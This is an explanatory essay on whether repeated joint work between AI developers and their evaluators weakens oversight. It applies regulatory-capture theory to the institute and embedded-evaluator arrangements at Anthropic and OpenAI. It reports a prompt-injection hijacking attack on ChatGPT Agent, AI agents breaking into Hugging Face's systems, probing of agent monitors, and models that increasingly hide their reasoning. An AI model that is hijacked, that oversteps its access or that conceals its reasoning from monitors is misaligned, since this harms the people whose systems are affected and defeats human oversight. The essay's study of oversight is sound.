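# Does repeated joint work with AI developers weaken or strengthen independent oversight?

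## What are regulatory capture and independence, and why does joint work put them in question?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting, and commentators have invoked it after most financial crises and industrial disasters since. It now comes up in the oversight of artificial intelligence, where government institutes, outside evaluators and AI companies test models together, write technical standards together and in some cases share offices. Here, *joint work* means repeated testing, drafting or committee work that developers and their overseers do together, and an *overseer* is anyone whose task is to check a developer, whether a government official or an outside evaluator. Overseers who work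 beside developers for years may come to see things as they do and check them less strictly, but overseers who keep their distance may never learn enough to check them at all.

### Capture by favours and capture by culture

Until about 1970, most economists held what scholars now call the public interest view of regulation: markets sometimes fail (a factory pollutes a river, a patient cannot judge whether a drug is safe), and governments regulate to correct the failure. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and firms want it used for four purposes: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, control over competing or complementary products, and price fixing. Firms usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy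 attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He showed that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farms had more trucks and where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. He took this as evidence of the influence of farm and railway lobbies. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that long rail hauls may simply be more common in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks do less harm because the roads are emptier. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

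Stigler had barriers to entry in mind, which fits the worry that large AI developers might favour standards that small rivals cannot afford to meet. The worry that a tester might let a problem pass is closer to what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace the arrangement. An AI evaluation that a developer has weakened might still be worth having.

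Later writers distinguished two routes to capture. *Incentive capture* works through rewards and penalties, such as money, future jobs or continued access. *Cultural capture* works through shared identity, status and relationships, without any exchange of favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak used it to explain why American bank regulators sided so often with banks. The idea is much older. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, because as it aged it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and doesn't show whether the commission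 ever came to take that view.

Their own standard is strict. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about. The last requirement matters for joint work. Suppose an AI evaluator drifts towards a company's outlook over two years in its offices, without anyone at the company trying to cause it. The evaluator is not captured on this definition, even though oversight may have weakened.

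### When a fair regulator looks captured

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model of drug approval in which the regulator has no friends in the industry and no firm has more political clout than another. Large, established firms still get quicker approvals in the model.

The regulator watches a new drug in trials and has to choose when to stop watching and approve it. Harm to patients builds up as

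X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where t is the time under review, μ is the drug's true danger (the rate at which it harms people), σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. The regulator sees X and wants to know μ. The natural estimate, X(t)/t, has variance σ²/t, so uncertainty shrinks as the trials go on, but each extra month teaches less than the one before. Approval is hard to reverse, and a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation. A rational regulator therefore waits until the gain from approving exceeds both the expected damage and the value of what further waiting would reveal.

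A drug regulator knows more about a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it has less to learn by waiting and approves the firm's drugs sooner. In Carpenter's model this holds even for a firm whose safety reputation is below the industry average. Companies that enter the market for a disease early also get faster decisions than later entrants, even when the later drug is a known improvement, because organised patients press the regulator for a treatment.

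An outsider who compared approval times would see a regulator favouring big, old firms, and would diagnose capture if they followed Stigler's advice to infer a policy's purpose from its effects. Carpenter rejected that inference again in his essay for ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), reporting that his own model fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far better than Stigler's theory does. He has come to doubt whether "capture" is a useful word at all, because critics so often apply it to any decision they dislike.

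This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. An evaluator who has tested five models from one company knows its documentation, its engineers and where earlier tests went wrong, and may reasonably need less time for the sixth. A new company would wait longer even if no one meant to disadvantage it. But Carpenter's basic theory assumes that the regulator reads the evidence correctly, and cultural capture, if it happens, interferes with that reading. Familiarity with a company is also a weaker guide if its next model differs sharply from the last. Both explanations can be true, since Carpenter notes that the advantages of familiarity may add to those that large firms get through political influence.

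### Independence on paper and in practice

*Formal independence* is written into law, contract or funding rules, which set who appoints the director, who pays, and who may block a report's publication. *Working independence* is whether overseers in practice look for, report and act on unwelcome findings. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for working independence, whether the pressure comes from politicians or from industry.

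Kwak describes an American bank regulator that had legal authority but lacked independence in practice. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was and spared it further restrictions. The agency's funding weakened its independence, because it relied partly on fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have courted them by promising light regulation.

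An overseer can also act independently without formal independence. A developer might pay an outside tester and control its access, and the tester might still publish unfavorable findings because its reputation would be worthless otherwise. This arrangement could work for years, but it is fragile because it depends on the character and reputation of particular people, and the developer can end it.

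Researchers have tried to measure the gap between agencies' formal and actual independence. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, assessed agencies' actual independence separately from what their constitutions prescribe and looked for organisational, institutional and political reasons why the two differ. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied the same relation but only for independence from politicians. Their work therefore has limited application to AI, where the pressure at issue comes from companies and many overseers have a contract or voluntary agreement instead of a founding statute. The caution against inferring an overseer's conduct from its legal form still applies.

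### What AI overseers need from developers

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. Testers may ask a model to break into a simulated computer network, or try to get it to help with a dangerous biological procedure. A standards body has committees that write technical standards, usually by consensus among members. An AI standard might specify how a company should assess and document risks, and it can gain legal weight if a law refers to it. A government AI institute is a public body whose technical staff test models and advise ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, began as a research and testing body without a regulator's power to issue licences or fines.

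All of these overseers depend on the companies they are supposed to check, most obviously for access. A developer keeps an unreleased model on computers it controls, so nobody outside can test it unless the company agrees. Even after release, outsiders may have access only to the public version, which has its safeguards on, and some of the most informative tests need them off. An overseer without legal powers needs the developer's consent for this access, and the developer can withhold it.

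Few people know how the most advanced models are trained, and many of them work, or used to work, for the handful of companies that train them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) relays the general point that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies fully, which is one reason they turn to experts from the regulated industry. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to existing general law. He bases his prediction on interest-group theory and the history of earlier technologies. His argument is about legislation, and he does not measure how AI testers behave.

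Joint work can also require secrecy. Companies guard their training methods and internal test results as commercial secrets, and some details would be dangerous to publish, so they may share this information on condition of confidentiality. The overseer then learns things it cannot disclose, and other experts cannot check its reasoning.

Dependence of this kind does not prove that anything improper is happening. Thomas Mosk (2021), in *Captured by financial institutions?*, counted 240 lobby meetings that the European Commission's finance commissioner, his cabinet and the head of the finance department disclosed between December 2019 and September 2020. Financial firms and their trade associations accounted for 55% of them and consumer groups for 4%. Mosk is clear that the count cannot show capture, because officials may have been gathering facts they needed. The imbalance is still a reason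 for concern, because facts that come mostly from one side tend to favor that side.

### Three links and four explanations

Whether joint work weakens AI oversight or strengthens it depends on a chain of effects, and evidence about one link says little about the others:

1. Does contact change the overseer's outlook?
2. Does a changed outlook change decisions, such as which tests to run, what to publish and when to object?
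3. Are the changed decisions worse for the public, or better?

Hanretty and Koop make a similar point about regulatory agencies. They argue that people who believe independence improves policy are assuming that formal independence produces actual independence, that actual independence changes decisions, and that the changed decisions lead to better outcomes. Each step can fail. The second fails, for example, if an evaluator grows fond of a company's engineers but reports their model's faults anyway.

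Judging whether decisions got worse is the hardest part, and comparing results is not enough. Kwak, who thinks American financial deregulation was badly mistaken, concedes that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy and that many of the contested decisions were within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time. Bad decisions can also have causes other than industry influence. In the ProMarket collection, the economist Andrei Shleifer blames ideology, ignorance and narrow official missions for much poor regulation. He attributes the FDA's pause of a Covid-19 vaccine to the agency's incentives, because it suffers badly if a few people die from a product it allowed but hardly at all if thousands fall ill without one. An AI institute that delayed a model or cleared it too easily might be responding to similar pressures, without any company influence.

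The link between contact and outlook is hard to establish because overseers and developers can agree for at least four reasons. *Selection* means that they already agreed because of who was chosen or chose to take part. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, which suggests that the two sides drew on much the same people at different points in their careers. Selection can also run against industry, as when committed environmentalists apply to an environmental agency. *Learning* means that the overseer saw better evidence and changed their mind for good reason, as Carpenter's regulator does. *Socialisation* means that taking part in a group lastingly changed the person's norms or outlook. *Incentives* lead the overseer to say agreeable things because access, income or a future job depends on it, though they may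 privately think otherwise.

Selection, incentives, learning and socialisation should each produce different evidence. If selection explains the agreement, it will be there on the first day. If incentives explain it, it should weaken when the reward disappears, so former evaluators with nothing to gain would speak more freely than current ones. Learning and socialisation are harder to tell apart, because both grow with time spent together and both can outlast it. A shift in the overseer's views on questions where they received no new evidence, such as how far the company's managers deserve trust, would suggest socialisation. If outside experts given the same information reached the same view, that would suggest learning, though secrecy often prevents that check in AI.

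Kwak admits that such evidence is rare. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that he cannot isolate the effect of culture on regulators' decisions, since any decision has several sufficient causes. The most promising evidence comes from fields that practise *rotation*, replacing each inspector, examiner or evaluator after a set time. If the newcomer works under the same rules and pay and finds more problems, the post's incentives are an unlikely explanation. But a newcomer lacks the predecessor's friendships and knowledge, so they could report more problems because they are less influenced by friendships or because they are less informed. Distinguishing the two requires an independent record of the actual problems.

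## How closely do AI evaluators and developers now work together?

Outside testing of AI models began as short, informal exercises. By late 2026, government scientists were examining models before release, and some private evaluators had desks and computers at the developer's offices. The arrangements differ in what the evaluators see, who pays them, what they may publish and who can end the work.

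### Testing by the British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it began by consulting both and later gave them continuing access to its systems at several stages of development. It says governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) helps it strengthen its defences.

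OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was among the first companies to sign such agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites and software for its user. CAISI's team had access before launch, which helped them learn how the system fitted together, and they attacked the released version afterwards. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions that the agent reads and obeys. The full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers that the agent could reach in that session and posed as the user on any website where the user had logged in.

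Early access helped CAISI understand the system it later broke into, as supporters of joint work would predict. The result was also the kind a company wants, because OpenAI could fix the flaws and present the episode as a success, and the finding did not threaten the product's future. If an institute judged a model too dangerous to release, that would strain the relationship much more.

The agreements are voluntary, so a company can end one by withholding its next model, and a new government can end one by redirecting the institute's staff to other work. Bills that would let US officials block dangerous models have not become law. The institutes do have an advantage over private evaluators because the state funds them, and a developer that shut them out would probably have to explain why to a government.

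### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside a company on an ongoing basis, with access close to an employee's. The best-known ones work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control.

METR's early dealings with developers were much looser. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, that tested OpenAI's GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces the team's caveat that a reliable judgement of the risks would require it to test the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). In a later statement in the same post, METR described its pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal. The companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits,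 but it had no formal arrangement and no commitment that access would continue.

Contact has since become routine. METR lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026, and three of OpenAI's work. In one, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

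On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports, based on the company's post, that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

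Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the internal design of the models) stay off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if a risk question depends on them. This exclusion could matter a good deal if a hazard lies in the design, because METR would need Anthropic's approval to see it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that safety researchers at OpenAI warned in 2026 that new architectures might make models more capable and also harder to understand or control.

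METR may publish its own assessments of risk levels, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that METR had proposed its own terms the day before, including private interviews with staff and openness about limits on access.

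In return, the six accept binding confidentiality agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also weakens a check on the team's independence. If the six gradually came to see things as Anthropic does, their METR colleagues would otherwise be well placed to notice, but they cannot check the team's evidence or reasoning.

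Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported in September that METR would use its own funding, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments. But developers including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to models and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage), which METR also uses for its other research and engineering. If METR fell out with Anthropic, it could therefore lose access it needs for that other work, as well as the audit. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also point to METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

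Anthropic does not seem to have started from these terms. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. The company told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. METR probably had more bargaining power than most evaluators, since it had its own money and a name that Anthropic wanted.

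Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is alone in the highest of its three tiers. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review.

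Starting new evaluators on restricted terms is sensible if, as Anthropic says, it needs to learn whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. But because Anthropic decides who moves up to less restricted terms, newcomers also have a reason to be agreeable. They might worry that a harsh first report would put a second at risk, even if nobody at Anthropic ever held it against them. This could lead to incentive capture, and the evaluators most exposed to it have the least standing to complain.

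Some security specialists doubt that the METR team can do much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, while also designing its own tests. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff.

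Supporters reply that a few people inside can see things that outsiders would miss, however many there were. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security says working inside is like watching how someone reaches their answers instead of marking their homework. METR's earlier work partly supports him, since one person found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, though that person looked at only one subset of systems. A small team can show that a problem exists much more easily than it can show that none does, so a reassuring report from six people is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

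Six people can use AI to read for them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did this when they investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because there was too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted their warning that AI agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Models have improved since, but an evaluator who relies on a developer's model to investigate that developer has a further problem, because the model's honesty may itself need checking. Krell proposes treating the team as a pilot and seeing whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

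### An evaluator that also sells the product

Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded partner on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It covers tests of whether models behave as their makers intend, tests of safeguards, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", although the two companies had yet to settle the details. The deal is not exclusive for either company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

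Unlike METR, Accenture accepts payment from Anthropic for its evaluation work. Anthropic defended this by citing the urgency of the task and said that in the long term the money should come from government or a common pool. It has also said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with its current arrangement with Accenture.

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and Anthropic became one of Accenture's select strategic partners, with a dedicated practice that helps companies adopt Claude. If Faculty's evaluators found that a new Claude model was unsafe for business use, publishing the finding would hurt a product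 that their colleagues were selling to clients. This does not show that Faculty's staff would hold back, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But the incentive exists even if nobody mentions it, and public funding of the evaluation alone would not remove it.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what independence should mean for embedded evaluators. The letter later passed 200 signatures. The signatories set three minimum conditions on commercial ties: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. They also wanted evaluators to control their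 findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, whatever the terms of its fee. METR appears to meet all three, although free tokens are a benefit the conditions do not clearly cover. The conditions concern only money and control, so they guard against incentive capture but do little about cultural capture. An evaluator could satisfy all three and still come to share the company's outlook through friendship and daily contact.

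### OpenAI's dismissals and its four assessors

OpenAI's dealings with embedded evaluators have been more troubled. In July 2026 agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, at first for two days on site and eventually for a total of six days over three visits. It provided a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's.

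Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Korbak, who had been the technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

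Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work, had asked the company to remove her access, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected that information had reached Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face records. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal system and also on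 Signal, an encrypted app, using disappearing messages. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, and that this was not the only reason. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to reporters, and all three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's secrets outside the company.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. For oversight, though, the effect on other employees matters as much as the true reason for the departures. Embedded evaluators depend on what staff choose to tell them, and staff who think they may lose their jobs over a conversation will say less. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had acted properly,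 because an employee who hears only that three colleagues have gone may not be able to tell whether the company was enforcing a legitimate rule about secrets or retaliating. Korbak suggested that companies write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They will examine different things on different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
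|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the run and access that OpenAI agrees to; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
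| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that assessors may receive material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, depending on the task. That is far more than early evaluators had. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve assessment team members and choose which staff they may talk to.

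Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, it may not publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means Apollo can publish an employee's account of an undocumented safety lapse only if OpenAI agrees that it is true.

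In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors can't see the company's internal chat, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and he notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Of the four, Goodfire is the least like an overseer in the usual sense, because its main audience is the company it examines.

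### The White House accord

There is now some outside pressure for these arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters pointed out that it left open how the reviews should work.

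The White House has since set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies still choose their own auditors, and will do so a month before those standards are due.

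The accord gives a company more reason not to expel its evaluators, because doing so would now break a public promise to the president, but the company can still do it. The accord may also lower expectations. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy it even though they fall short of what Altman had promised two weeks before the signing. A company that meets a loose commitment can claim to have kept its word while offering less than it once did.

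### What reaches the public

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still publish findings the developer would not choose to advertise. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers practise attacks. The institute reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range without human help in every run they completed, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Both Astra models had their safeguards off, which usually requires the developer's help.

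The result is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because the institute's finding supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had already given both models. A harder test would be a case in which the institute thought a model was more dangerous than its developer did. The institute also published caveats that made the result less alarming, including the absence of active defenders and a setup error that gave the models extra access at the start. Later that month, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, it reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and can better control what their visible reasoning reveals. This finding was probably less welcome to OpenAI, which had said after the October dismissals that it was committed to keeping its models open to monitoring.

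Published reports show only what an evaluator was willing and able to publish. Redactions are the most obvious gap, and evaluators can partly make up for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond any noted in the text. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the claim is specific and METR risks its reputation by making it.

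In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other joint projects. That work gave METR a better view of the evidence than an outsider could have had, but it also left METR with information it could not share. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

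Confidentiality rules can even prevent evaluators from saying what they have not seen. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR trains its staff to avoid confirming that they lack access to something, because a rival could work out a secret by elimination. Staff should also avoid saying, for example, that no laboratory has a certain capability, except in official communications. These precautions are reasonable for people who hold several companies' secrets. But when METR is silent on a subject, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing, saw nothing or had agreed to keep quiet.

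Outsiders can't tell when evaluators have held back out of caution unless the evaluators say so, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face investigation. They said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgements as they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings, and the report was damaging to OpenAI. Even so, their account is direct testimony that the wish for future access affects what evaluators write, and they had good reason to leave it out. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

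Incidents that become public through sources other than evaluators may begin to provide an independent record of what went wrong, which would help show how much evaluators miss or omit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If internal documents become public through the case, anyone will be able to compare them with what the evaluators reported at the time.

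## Why can repeated dealings produce both cooperation and capture?

METR and Redwood acknowledged that the hope of future invitations affected how they wrote up the Hugging Face break-in. That hope makes sense only between parties who expect to deal with each other again. Economists have worked out how this expectation can sustain either an honest or a corrupt relationship between an overseer and those it oversees, in much the same way.

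### The price of silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, described organisations with three levels: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent because the principal can't. One of his examples is a government, its defence department and a defence contractor. If the principal could see every reward that passed between the supervisor and the agent, a fixed salary would be enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. Hidden rewards can give the supervisor a reason to lie. Tirole imagines a production engineer who samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the two can secretly share the gains from a false report, the engineer will understate the faults. In the extreme case, the principal learns nothing from the reports and gains nothing by employing the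 engineer.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) applies this idea to regulation. In its model, Congress oversees a regulatory agency, which oversees a monopoly. The monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost monopoly that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as extra profit. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth. It cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it learns and report that it found nothing.

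The firm will pay for silence only if the agency has found that its costs are low. To prevent a deal, Congress has to make reporting worth at least as much to the agency as anything the firm can offer:

b ≥ R / (1 + λ)

where b is the agency's bonus for reporting the finding, R is the extra profit the firm keeps if the finding stays hidden, and λ is the waste involved in passing favours to officials. The firm spends 1 + λ dollars for every dollar's worth of benefit the official receives. The waste is larger if the law punishes bribery harshly or if officials dislike taking favours. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and it must spend $4 to give the official something worth $1. Its best offer is then worth $2.5 million, so Congress must pay at least that much for the finding.

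Such bonuses are expensive, so Congress in the model also reduces what the firm can gain from secrecy. If Congress can't verify the firm's costs, it offers terms closer to simple reimbursement. The firm then has less hidden profit to protect, but also less reason to economise. The public therefore pays more because capture is possible, even if nobody takes a favour.

The model fits some parts of AI testing well. Much like the agency, an evaluator who has watched an AI model break into a simulated network can demonstrate it or stay silent. An evaluator's judgement that a company's managers are careless is harder to prove. The developer's stake can be large if a bad finding would delay a launch.

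The AI arrangements look worse than the model in two ways, though. METR has no Congress to set its pay, so its reward for an unwelcome finding is probably mostly its reputation. And λ may be unusually small. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour always costs the firm more than it is worth to the official, but free access to AI models may well cost a developer less than it is worth to an evaluator. Such access is also legal and easy to justify. If favours cost developers little, the reward for candour has to be larger to outweigh them.

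### Deals that no court will enforce

Laffont and Tirole assumed that a firm and an agency would keep a secret bargain. Neither can sue if the other breaks it, so something else must enforce it. Tirole had already suggested that long relationships do this, and he thought this helped explain why organisations hire consulting firms and why governments keep independent civil servants who move from post to post.

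*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as a result of repeated dealings. Each side keeps its word today because it wants the other's favours tomorrow, so the outcome depends on how much each side values the future. The model is meant to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. Olney had predicted that the railway commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. In Martimort's model, by contrast, an ageing agency can serve the industry even if no official's opinion changes.

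Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010), in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*, conclude that the threat of capture grows with the frequency of contact and with how long both sides expect it to last. They argue from this for shorter terms of office, and they report a second argument for them from later work by Martimort and a co-author. Small favours pass unnoticed, but large ones take effort to hide. Suppose the effort needed to hide a favour rises with the square of its size. One favour of size 10 then takes 100 units of effort to hide, while ten favours of size 1 take 10 units altogether. A firm would therefore rather spread its favours over years, which it can't do with a regulator who leaves after one year. A large gift from an AI company to an evaluator the week before a contested launch would look terrible, but years of small courtesies would attract little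 notice.

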